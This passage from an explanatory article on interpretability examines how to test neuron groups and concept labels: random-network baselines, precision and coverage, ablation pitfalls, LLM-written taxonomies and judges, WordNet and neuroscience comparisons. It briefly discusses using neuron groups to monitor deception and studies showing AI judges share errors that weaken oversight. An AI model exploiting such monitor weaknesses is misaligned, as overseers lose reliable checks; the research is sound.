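| Accuracy of probes that use a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Success in making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One version of the partly random baseline could still do some real learning, because it only had to keep each feature's direction fairly close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). But Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test on artificial data for which they knew the correct features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the correct features, even though they reproduced 71% of the variance in the data. Good scores on the usual tests therefore don't guarantee that a method has found the right units.

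Both studies concern autoencoder features, so they do not establish how neuron groups would score. The equivalent check for neuron groups is to randomise the network and repeat the entire procedure, including the clustering, the classifiers and the matching. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for linear probes, comparing trained models with 100 randomised copies:

- Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but at no layer were they distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies.
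- Probes for parts of speech beat the randomised copies only in the middle layers.
- Probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M explained about 45% of the variance using the word vectors alone. Passing these vectors through random layers reduced this only to about 38%. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random one.

The last result shows how much the choice of null comparison matters. Wu and colleagues also predicted the coordinates of cities, and their probes explained 43% to 68% of the variance in all 17 models but almost none when they shuffled the labels. Against shuffled labels, the models' map of the world looks like an outstanding success. The Pythia result suggests that a good part of it may already exist in the word vectors, before the layers do any work. (The two studies used different models and lists of places, so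 the percentages are not directly comparable.)

A concept can still be present when the comparison with random networks gives a poor result. BERT's early layers do contain information about parts of speech, most of which comes directly from the words. Likewise, a group with a ratio of 6 in both a trained and a random network does respond to cooking text and might be useful as a filter, but its ratio isn't evidence that training gave the network a concept of cooking.

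Some measurements do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. Dravid and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons in different models that respond most similarly to each other. They found few pairs in untrained networks, and unlike in trained networks, the number did not grow consistently with model size.

### How often the group is right

Suppose a group fires on 60% of cooking tokens and 10% of other tokens, so its firing ratio is 6. If 1% of tokens are about cooking, 100,000 tokens include 1,000 cooking tokens and 99,000 others. The group fires on 600 of the cooking tokens and 9,900 of the others, so only 5.7% of its 10,500 firings are on cooking tokens.

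In general, if R is the firing ratio and p is the concept's share of all tokens,

precision = R × p ÷ (R × p + 1 − p)

The same group therefore has a very different precision in different texts:

| Share of tokens about cooking | Share of firings that are correct |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 86% |
| 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |

Researchers often test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in the top row. Results on ordinary text would be closer to the lower rows. If a concept makes up 1% of tokens, the selectivity ratio must be 99 for half of the group's firings to be correct. This matters most for the concepts that safety researchers care about, such as deception, which are probably rare in normal use.

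The ratio doesn't measure coverage, or recall, the share of a concept's tokens that the group fires on. Suppose one group fires on 60% of cooking tokens and 1% of others, while another fires on 0.6% and 0.01%. Both have a ratio of 60, and if 1% of tokens are about cooking, about 38% of each group's firings are on cooking tokens. But the first group fires on 600 of every 1,000 cooking tokens, while the second fires on six.

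Low coverage may just mean that the group's name is too broad, as when a group named "cooking" responds only to instructions for making pastry.

Two neurons that seem to have the same meaning can differ greatly in how well they identify a concept. Dravid and colleagues used each of two neurons that respond to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a large collection of code in several programming languages. One neuron reached an F1 score of 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 from choosing functions at random. The second neuron seems to respond to web programming more broadly, including other languages that resemble JavaScript. Both would look like JavaScript neurons to someone who compared JavaScript only with ordinary prose.

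Some tests measure only coverage. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) guessed what neurons in an image classifier respond to from the photographs that activated them most. They then generated new images of each concept and recorded how often the neuron responded strongly. For one neuron, "curly dense coat" got a strong response 98% of the time and "small round beards" only 26%, so the second guess was probably wrong. On average, concepts from their method activated the neuron 86% of the time, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. But their method leaves out neurons without a clear preference, which may account for some of the gain. A neuron that responds to all dogs would also score high for "curly dense coat" if the generated images all showed curly-haired dogs.

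### Selectivity and importance

A group can detect a concept very well without contributing to the model's output. Researchers argued about this for years using image classifiers and single units, before most work moved to language models.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and compared the damage to the network's performance with each unit's class selectivity index. If the network relied mainly on selective units, removing them should have done the most damage. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage.

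*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, getting every example of one class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The paper found that removing a single unit could sharply lower accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity predicted these drops reasonably well. But Leavitt and Morcos later pointed out that the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for.

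In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with an extra term in the loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity. They argued that removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a drop in accuracy of roughly two percentage points. On a harder set of photographs, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

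In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits while pushing the neurons into clusters that each specialised in one digit. Accuracy was about 98.5% with or without the clusters. The clustered networks relied on more separate pathways for each digit and were somewhat worse at recognising heavily blurred images (28% accuracy instead of 32%). So, at least on an easy task, an image classifier can perform about equally well whether or not its neurons form groups that match human categories.

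These experiments undermine the assumption that selective units must be important. They don't show that selective units are useless in networks that have them, and class labels for photographs are a narrow kind of concept. The evidence from language models is more mixed. Removing the Chinese neurons in Wu and colleagues' audit had a specific effect in every model. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the average surprisal of a Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats per token, compared with 0.5 nats for an English sentence. An increase of 10.7 nats means the model's typical probability for the correct token fell by a factor of about 44,000.

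The same audit found that highly selective single neurons were bad for steering the model. When Wu and colleagues fixed the most selective neuron for a concept at a set value, the model's writing got worse but was no more about the concept. A direction spread over the whole residual stream worked much better. They subtracted the average activations for neutral sentences from those for sentences about Paris, and added a multiple of the difference while Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short everyday story. At a moderate strength, the story included a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "Parisian".

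Steering of this kind tests whether activity in the model can produce a behaviour. The equivalent for a neuron group is to raise the activity of all its neurons together, in their usual proportions. Wu and colleagues built their direction from labelled sentences, so its success does not show that a group found without labels would work. The swaps between the China and Nigeria feature groups, described earlier, come closer to showing this.

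### What removal adds, and how it misleads

Removing a group tests whether the model's output depends on it, which activation data alone cannot show. But removal can make a group seem more specific or less important than it is.

Damage to general ability makes a group look more specific than it is. Suppose removing the cooking group raises the loss on recipes by 0.60, compared with 0.10 for random groups of the same size. If removing the cooking group also raises the loss on football and law by 0.55, the model has mostly lost something it needs for all text. Dravid and colleagues found that removing all the neurons that recur across models, which are unusually selective, sharply reduced the model's performance. A result like this shows that the neurons matter, but not that any of them matter for their apparent concepts.

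Researchers therefore need to measure damage on the concept and elsewhere, for both the real group and the random ones. They should also try more than one way of removing a group. Setting neurons to zero can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, which may itself cause some of the damage. Setting them to their average activation instead can do even more damage, as it did in the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied.

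Backup pathways cause the opposite mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal parts, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1.

| Test | Effect on the output |
| --- | --- |
| Remove A (set it to 0) | None |
| Remove B | None |
| Remove both | Always 0 |
| Force A to 1 when the input is 0 | Changes from 0 to 1 |
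| Force B to 1 when the input is 0 | Changes from 0 to 1 |

A researcher who removed A and B one at a time would conclude that neither does anything. A researcher who looked for the smallest part of the network that works alone could pick either A or B, but would have no evidence for preferring one. Forcing each part on would show that both affect the output. The six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B behave somewhat like this. Real networks can also compensate for a removed part, which researchers call the hydra effect.

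If removing a cooking group has no effect, the model may not use the group, or other neurons may replace it. Removing several groups together and forcing the cooking group on can help distinguish these possibilities. But in a large network, the backup neurons may differ between prompts, and nobody knows in advance which combinations to remove.

With so many possible tests, researchers can easily keep trying until one gives the expected answer. Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argues that researchers rely too much on intuition and should test hypotheses that could clearly fail. Before testing the cooking group, they could predict that removing it will raise the loss at least twice as much on recipes as on furniture-assembly manuals, and that removing a matched random group will do the same in fewer than 5% of cases. If the prediction fails, they should drop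 the claim that the model uses the group specifically for cooking.

### What a high ratio supports

Suppose the cooking group's ratio of 6 holds on new passages, exceeds the ratios of matched random groups after correction for the number of tests, and falls to 1.5 when researchers repeat the procedure on randomised copies of the network. They can then conclude that, in text like the test passages, these neurons respond more to cooking than to the alternatives tested, and that training produced most of this preference. These results don't establish that the group is the model's only representation of cooking, or that "cooking" is a better name for it than an untested related concept.

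How much more evidence researchers need depends on how they want to use the group. To use it as a monitor, they need to know its precision and coverage on realistic text. A group that passively reflects deception would still be useful even if the model doesn't rely on it, as long as it keeps working when the model or its inputs change. To edit the model by switching the group off, they need removal tests that show a specific effect and a check that the behaviour doesn't return through a backup pathway.

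## What goes wrong when a language model writes the list of concepts?

A test of neuron groups needs a list of concepts, and researchers increasingly ask a language model to write it. Feldhus and Kopf describe the wide spread of a method that uses GPT-4 to explain neurons based on the text that activates them most. Using a language model saves a lot of work, but it can make the test circular. If the concepts, names or judgements come from the same source as the groups, or a similar one, they can agree with the groups even when neither matches how people divide things up.

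### Three jobs for a language model

| Job | What the model receives | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose the taxonomy | A request, perhaps with sample texts | The list and the groups both reflect which words tend to occur together |
| Name the groups | The passages that activate a group most | The model returns a name even if the group has no common theme |
| Judge the names | A name and some passages | The judge accepts mistakes that it would have made itself |

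Some pipelines automate almost every step. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model writes descriptions of signals inside another model, and people provide no labels or judgements. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built agents that propose explanations of a feature, choose prompts to test them, and revise the explanations in a loop.

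The check is fully circular when the model under study writes the list of concepts. Suppose a model barely distinguishes rugby from football. If researchers ask it for a list of sports concepts, it may give "ball games" instead of the two sports, and one of its neuron groups may match that concept very well. The researchers would never learn that the model barely separates two sports that most people tell apart.

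In practice, the test is usually only partly circular, because the list comes from a different model trained on similar text. For example, ChatGPT has named clusters from BERT, and Claude has judged clusters from Gemma. The second model might list rugby and football separately, which would expose the first model's failure to separate them. But if both models picked up the same confusion from their training text, the test will still miss it.

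Neither kind of problem makes the whole test worthless, because the activations still come from the network. If a language model names a group "cooking" and the group doesn't respond to recipes that people wrote, the name is wrong no matter where it came from.

### Taxonomies drawn from text

A language model might list "knife", "oven", "chef" and "simmer" under "kitchen", because these words often appear in the same passages. Someone sorting the words by kind would probably call them a tool, an appliance, a job and an action. A neuron group that reflects the same co-occurrences would match "kitchen" well, but the match would be weak evidence that the network represents tools or jobs as people do.

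At a broad level, models' categories do resemble people's. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) clustered the representations of 1,049 items in more than 40 language models. In every model, the clusters matched human categories better than chance. But most models' representations correlated only weakly, below 0.2, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. (Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.)

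Agreement is worse for narrow categories. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compared the examples that Italian speakers and language models gave for everyday categories, and found less than 25% alignment. Llama-3.1-70B named 26 real kinds of orchid, while people named five. The models also invented examples, so someone has to check a detailed list before using it.

*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) compared model-written taxonomies of software problems with human ones. The model-written taxonomies covered most of the human categories, but one method produced more than three times as many categories as people did on one dataset. A longer list makes it more likely that a neuron group will match a concept by chance.

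In the same comparison, results were stable across the language models that wrote the taxonomies. This is evidence of reliability, but it also suggests that switching models would do little to remove a bias the models share.

### A name for any group

The earliest large effort to label clusters from a language model used human annotators. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted BERT's representations of about 210,000 words from news articles into 1,000 clusters. These are clusters of words in context rather than neurons. Three annotators looked at 279 clusters from the final layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

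The annotators started with no labels and added them as they went, ending with 174. The 87% therefore measures how often people could see a common theme after looking at the words. Far fewer clusters matched concepts that existed beforehand. Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with standard lists and counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words had the same tag. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, patterns of capitalisation 23%, and WordNet, a human-made dictionary of word relations, 4%.

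Even this comparison was slightly circular, because a classifier built on BERT assigned the part-of-speech tags. But the classifier was trained on existing tagged data, so the effect is probably small.

The 87% also has no baseline, but *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) provides one for a similar task. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was random. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a single "neuron", meaning one entry of BERT's final output vector. Others contained the sentences that scored highest along a random direction in BERT's activations.

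| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
| --- | --- |
| A neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| A random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random choice | 4 of 29 (14%) |

BERT gives similar sentences similar representations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The patterns the annotators found were real, but they revealed very little about the neurons themselves. The patterns also changed with the text. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and its top sentences from novels fitted neither pattern. Across four collections of text, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

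People chose these names, so the problem isn't specific to language models, but a language model can repeat it at a much larger scale. In 2023, a team that included some of the BERT researchers had ChatGPT name about 39,000 clusters and concluded that its names were accurate and richer in meaning than the human labels. However, a richer name implies more about the cluster. "German cities in football reports" is more specific than "cities", and the extra detail may describe the sample of news articles rather than anything BERT has learned.

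A language model can give a group a name that fits only some of its members. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* grouped sparse autoencoder features by their weights and used GPT-4o-mini to name both the features and the groups. One group in GPT-2 Small had 11 features. Six had names related to food, such as adding olive oil or baking for a set time. Of the other five, two had names about punctuation, and the rest had names about spatial relationships, adjustments to a setting, and numbers. GPT-4o-mini described the whole group as responding to "culinary processes and ingredients related to cooking".

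According to the post, the individual names were misleading and the group name revealed what the features have in common. This could be right, since recipes contain many numbers and punctuation marks. But a namer that received six food features and five unrelated ones might well give the same group name, and the post did not name any random groups for comparison. The named groups also cover only a small part of Gemma-2-2B's features, because the clustering algorithm left more than 90% of them unclustered.

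### Judges that share the namer's mistakes

A second language model often checks the names. Suppose the first model names 100 groups and gets 30 wrong, so its true accuracy is 70%. If the checker accepts all the correct names and catches 24 of the wrong ones, the measured accuracy is 76%. A checker that shares many of the first model's biases might catch only 12, which would raise the measured accuracy to 88% even though it misses more errors.

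*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when language models judged one another's answers to test questions. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company or family. In the experiments on random networks, Heap and colleagues used one Llama model both to write descriptions and to test them, which offers no protection against shared mistakes.

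Using a judge from another company only partly guards against shared mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which choose from fixed options instead of writing an answer. The two kinds of judge made many of the same mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

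These studies are about test answers and written work, so they don't measure how often judges share mistakes about neuron groups. I expect the problem to be at least as bad with neuron groups, since nobody has an answer key for them.

### High scores without reading the name

Some judging tasks are so easy to game that the score is weak evidence of how well a name fits its feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test called fuzzing. A judge receives a feature's description and some passages with certain tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The marked tokens strongly activate the feature in the real examples and are chosen at random in the false ones.

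Chen studied 500 features of GPT-2 Small from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's software. False examples had 3.6 marks on average, and real ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks scored 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language-model judges. The score averages the accuracy on real and false examples. This rule required advance information about how many marks the false examples had. A version without that information still scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the judges.

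The judges may not have used this shortcut. When Chen removed it, the score of the one judge tested this way barely changed. But a score of 84% is not good evidence for a description if a rule that doesn't use the description can score higher.

Chen therefore proposes that the judge must beat every simple rule that ignores the description, and must lose this advantage when researchers swap in descriptions of other features. One judge came close to meeting both requirements on ordinary passages without the shortcuts. It predicted where 49 features would activate, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it used the right descriptions and 0.01 when it used shuffled ones. So these descriptions contained information about the features.

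### Real clusters and decoys

Another kind of test leaves out the names and checks only whether a judge can recognise a cluster. An experiment posted online in 2026 used k-means to sort about 25 million activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first into 64 clusters and eventually into 2,048. These clusters are again groups of inputs, not neurons. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received two sets of 20 snippets with the relevant tokens highlighted. One set came from a single cluster, and the other was a decoy with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters.

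The judge identified the real cluster about 97% of the time and the real sparse autoencoder feature 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison was strongly biased in favour of the clusters, because it used the best 0.01% of available snippets for each of the 64 large clusters but about the best half for each autoencoder feature.

An accuracy of 97% shows that the top snippets are not an arbitrary mixture, but they could share only something very simple. Several clusters consisted of the word "in", such as "in" at the start of a sentence or in medical text. A judge could pick out any of these because the same word is highlighted in every snippet, and even an untrained network might produce such clusters. Taking the decoys from another "in" cluster would show whether the judge can also recognise the medical context.

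Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used a harder comparison of this kind in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They took 50 neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 4B and collected up to 4,096 passages that strongly activated each one. They divided each neuron's passages into clusters, using either k-means on the other neurons' activations or the features of a transcoder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received ten passages from each of two clusters and had to say which cluster another passage came from. Both clusters belonged to the same neuron, so Claude couldn't succeed just by recognising what activates that neuron.

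A second test checked whether a few neurons are enough to identify a cluster. The judge received passages that activated the four neurons most closely associated with each cluster, instead of passages from the cluster itself.

| Method | Matching to clusters | Matching to closest neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| Ordinary transcoder | 93.7% | 73.1% |
| Three transcoders that tie features to neurons | 91.8% to 92.7% | 59.8% to 65.7% |
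| Two published Gemma Scope transcoders | 79.3% to 87.0% | 64.5% to 69.4% |

K-means did about as well as the ordinary transcoder on both tests, given the margins of error, and better than the more elaborate designs on the second. Simple clustering seems to find coherent themes that a few neurons can largely account for. A high score from a judge is therefore weak evidence for a learned decomposition, because a much simpler method gets a similar score.

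Neither test required the judge to name a concept or compare the clusters with a human taxonomy. The results show that Claude can tell the clusters apart. People probably could too, but Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they ran no systematic human evaluation.

### Why researchers use language models anyway

The best argument for using language models is that few research teams could pay people to make so many judgements. The cluster tests on just 50 neurons took about 23,000 calls to Claude. Dalvi and colleagues labelled only one layer of BERT because annotation was expensive.

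Language models can also suggest concepts that researchers would not have thought of, which addresses one of the main weaknesses of fixed lists. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, tried this with image classifiers. One model captioned the images that most activated a neuron, and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the captions into five possible names. An image generator then made ten pictures for each name, and the final choice depended partly on how strongly the neuron responded to them. Human raters were more than twice as likely to choose the resulting name as the best one than the name from the best competing method. (The competitors included two that choose from fixed lists.)

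People often approve of model-written taxonomies as well. In *ReLTEx* (2026), language models added concepts to existing taxonomies, and three people checked each addition in a sample. They generally found the new concepts correctly placed, at the right level of detail and not redundant.

These results are good reasons to use a language model to suggest concepts, but they don't show that the suggestions describe a network correctly. Raters can prefer the best of several wrong names, and a concept can fit neatly into a taxonomy even if no neuron group responds to it.

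### Ways to reduce the circularity

Researchers can finalize the list of concepts before they group the neurons. This stops anyone from tailoring the concepts to the groups, as the BERT annotators did when they built their labels from the clusters. But it doesn't remove biases from shared training text, and a fixed list will miss groups that nobody expected. A reasonable compromise is to let the language model propose concepts from half of the data, then freeze the list and test it on the other half.

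Researchers can also have the language model name each neuron separately, without showing it which others belong to the same group, and then check whether members of a group have similar names more often than chance would predict. The cooking cluster in GPT-2 Small would probably pass. If 5% of all features had food-related names, a random set of 11 would contain six or more of them less than once in 100,000 draws. The post doesn't give the real share, so this is only a rough guide. Blind naming misses patterns that appear only in the group as a whole, because no single neuron's name would reveal them.

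Using people as judges removes the most direct form of circularity, but people are expensive and find patterns even in random directions. A practical option is to have people check a random sample of the language model's judgements and use the results to correct for its error rate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends doing this for each combination of judge and model, since a judge that rates one model accurately can overrate another.

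The most useful remedy is probably to send random groups of neurons through the same naming and judging steps as the real groups, which takes little extra work. This extends the random-group comparison from selectivity ratios to names. Real groups may outscore random ones too easily, so it also helps to swap names between related groups, such as cooking and gardening. If the judge accepts "gardening" for the cooking group, it may only be checking for household topics or instructions.

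Finally, researchers can check whether the agreement survives after they control for the similarity of word embeddings, the vectors that a model starts with for each word. For every pair of concepts, they record how similarly the neuron groups respond to the two concepts (g), how close they are in the taxonomy (t) and how similar their word embeddings are (e). The partial correlation is the correlation between g and t that remains after removing what a linear model can predict from e:

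r(g, t | e) = [r(g, t) − r(g, e) × r(t, e)] ÷ √[(1 − r(g, e)²)(1 − r(t, e)²)]

Suppose g and t have a correlation of 0.40. If each also has a correlation of 0.60 with e, the partial correlation is (0.40 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.06, so word similarity explains nearly all of the agreement. If their correlations with e are 0.30, the partial correlation is 0.34, and most of the agreement remains. Shuffling the concepts in the taxonomy would show whether 0.34 could arise by chance. The usual significance test would be misleading because each concept appears in many pairs.

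Controlling for embedding similarity can remove real agreement between the neuron groups and the taxonomy. "Oven" and "simmer" have similar embeddings partly because both words are about cooking, so a low partial correlation doesn't prove that a cooking group is meaningless. The control can also leave in agreement that comes from grammar and word order, because an embedding comparison ignores them and both the groups and the taxonomy may reflect such patterns in the training text.

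## Do human-made classifications of concepts give a better test?

Nobody could have adjusted an existing human classification to fit a network's neuron groups, so a match with one is stronger evidence than a match with a list that a language model wrote for the test.

Human-made classifications are only partly independent of a network's training text. Dictionary compilers share a language with the people who write that text, so a network that copies patterns from it will agree with the dictionary to some extent. People also usually made these classifications for another purpose, such as looking up words or studying the brain, so the classifications can fit a network poorly.

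### WordNet

The standard example is WordNet, a database of English that researchers at Princeton University began in the 1980s. It groups words with the same meaning, such as "car" and "automobile", into synsets and links the synsets to one another. The most useful links for this purpose are "is-a" links, such as "a terrier is a dog" and "a dog is an animal". *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) calls the more general word a hypernym and the more specific one a hyponym. A researcher can take everything below "animal" as examples of animals, and do the same at any level of detail.

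But the levels are uneven. WordNet has one route from "dog" to "animal" that takes two steps, through "domestic animal", and another that takes seven, through "canine", "carnivore", "mammal" and other zoological ranks. So two researchers could disagree about how far apart the concepts are.

WordNet also divides meanings very finely. It has seven noun senses of "dog", including a sausage and a metal support for firewood. Ordinary text doesn't come with sense labels, so someone has to add them or accept some wrong ones.

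WordNet's coverage is a bigger problem for language models. It has no is-a hierarchy for adjectives and adverbs, leaves out pronouns and prepositions, and has no entry for a polite refusal or a change of subject. It also has no concept for "about to complete a common phrase", which was the largest class among Shilov and colleagues' groups, according to an LLM's labels.

Researchers often have to simplify WordNet before using it. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) kept only nouns that were single tokens in the model Gemma and had one meaning among the candidates. Many concepts have several parents, so they kept the parent with the longest path to the top, then skipped over concepts without a suitable word. These choices are reasonable, but different ones would give a different tree.

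### What ConceptX found

In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (2022), Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues compared clusters with several human classifications at once. Their method, ConceptX, clusters words in context rather than neurons. They took about 25,000 different words from news articles, with up to ten contexts each, and sorted them into 1,000 clusters at every layer of seven older language models.

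As in Dalvi and colleagues' study of BERT, a match meant that at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the category. (The printed formula divides by the size of the category instead of the cluster. But then a cluster would need 90% of all nouns to match "noun", and at most one cluster per layer could do that, so the published results must use the cluster's size.)

| Classification | Share of clusters that matched |
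| --- | --- |
| WordNet | 11% to 21%, depending on the model |
| LIWC, a dictionary of psychological categories | 5% to 16% |
| Parts of speech | up to about 25% |
| Two sets of grammatical roles | up to 7% and 14% |
| Shared strings of letters | up to 48% |
| Any of the lists | 43.6% to 72.4% |

XLM-R, a multilingual model, has the highest overall figure, but this is less impressive than it looks because multilingual models split words into many small pieces, and many of their clusters consist of words that share a string of letters. Several English-only models matched WordNet better.

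The results also varied by layer, with WordNet and LIWC categories matching best in the early layers and grammatical categories in the later ones. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to context, because in their test a word's part of speech depended on the sentence but its WordNet category didn't.

The 90% rule tests whether a cluster is pure but not whether it covers the category. A cluster containing only city names would match "proper noun", although "cities" is a better label.

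Between 27.6% and 56.4% of the clusters matched none of the categories. Many of these had a clear theme that spanned more than one category. For example, one cluster combined places with their adjectives, and another contained different forms of verbs with similar meanings. Sajjad and colleagues found that combinations of three categories could describe most of the unmatched clusters. There are many possible combinations (50 categories give 19,600 triples), so a good check would be to run the same search on random clusters.

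### Human similarity judgements

Researchers can avoid categories by asking people how similar two concepts are. The MEN dataset contains such ratings for 3,000 pairs of words. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) compared these ratings with the neurons of three Pythia language models, using a method known as ExpertLens.

For each concept, they tested every neuron as a detector on 400 sentences about the concept and 1,000 about other concepts. Neurons with an average precision of at least 0.5 counted as "experts". They measured the similarity of two concepts by the Jaccard overlap of their experts, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If "cat" and "dog" have 100 experts each and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 33%.

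These overlaps had a rank correlation with the human ratings of 0.79 in the largest model and 0.70 in the smallest, which has 70 million parameters. People's ratings correlated with one another at 0.84, so the largest model had little room for improvement. The model's vectors for single words did far worse, at 0.25 or less.

People provided the ratings, but the language model Mistral-7B generated the sentences. As Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, a sentence about cats may also mention dogs. If Mistral's sentences about cats mention dogs more often than trucks, "cat" will share more experts with "dog" than with "truck" for that reason alone.

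These experts were also chosen using labels. To test unsupervised groups, a researcher could instead record how strongly every group responds to each concept and compare those profiles. Even a perfect result would not provide names for the groups, because similarity ratings don't include categories.

### Divisions from neuroscience

Brain scans suggest that people use largely separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning (such as maths and code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about other people. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have similar divisions. They ran six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from these four domains.

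Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored every MLP neuron on each pair:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the neuron affects the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron gets a high score only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and that response supports the right answer. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, then calculated the Jaccard overlap between the neuron sets for every pair of tasks.

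The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In a model with two million neurons, each task would have 2,000 top neurons. An overlap of 12.9% would mean that two tasks share about 457 of them, and an overlap of 3.0% would mean about 117. Two random sets of the same size would share about two, so even tasks from different domains share many more top neurons than expected by chance.

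To check that these neurons matter, they took the top neurons for one task and changed their activations while the model performed a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, but only 2.5 when the domains differed.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
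| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which accounts for 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Nine of the 20 formal reasoning tasks are arithmetic or simple variations on it. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference in accuracy loss could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

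The losses would also have been smaller if Han and colleagues had set the neurons to zero. They instead replaced each activation with its value on the alternative prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within the language domain was 19.6 points with replacement and 8.5 points with zeroing. The same-domain loss was still larger than the cross-domain loss with either method.

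The separation was strongest among the most important neurons. Same-domain overlap was 5.4 times cross-domain overlap for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%.

### The adjusted Rand index

Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by neuron overlap, without using the domain labels, and cut the result into four clusters. These agreed with the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The index counts pairs of items that both groupings put together, and corrects for chance:

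ARI = (T − E) ÷ (M − E)

Here T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. If one grouping puts A pairs together, the other puts B together, and there are N pairs in all, then E = A × B/N is the number expected by chance and M = (A + B)/2. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones average about 0.

Suppose people sort six items into {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, while an algorithm returns {a, b} and {c, d, e, f}. Then A = 6, B = 7, N = 15 and T = 4, which gives E = 2.8 and M = 6.5. Putting one of the six items in the wrong group therefore lowers the index from 1 to 1.2/3.7 = 0.32.

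When groups differ in size, though, a clustering can score high even if it fails completely on the smaller ones. For example, a clustering could get language and formal reasoning exactly right but mix up the physical and social tasks, with five of one and four of the other in each cluster. Its index would still be 0.81, because the 190 pairs of formal tasks dominate the count. A score of 0.78 therefore doesn't establish that the clustering separated physical from social reasoning. The overlaps in the table are better evidence for that.

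### Could the tasks explain the result?

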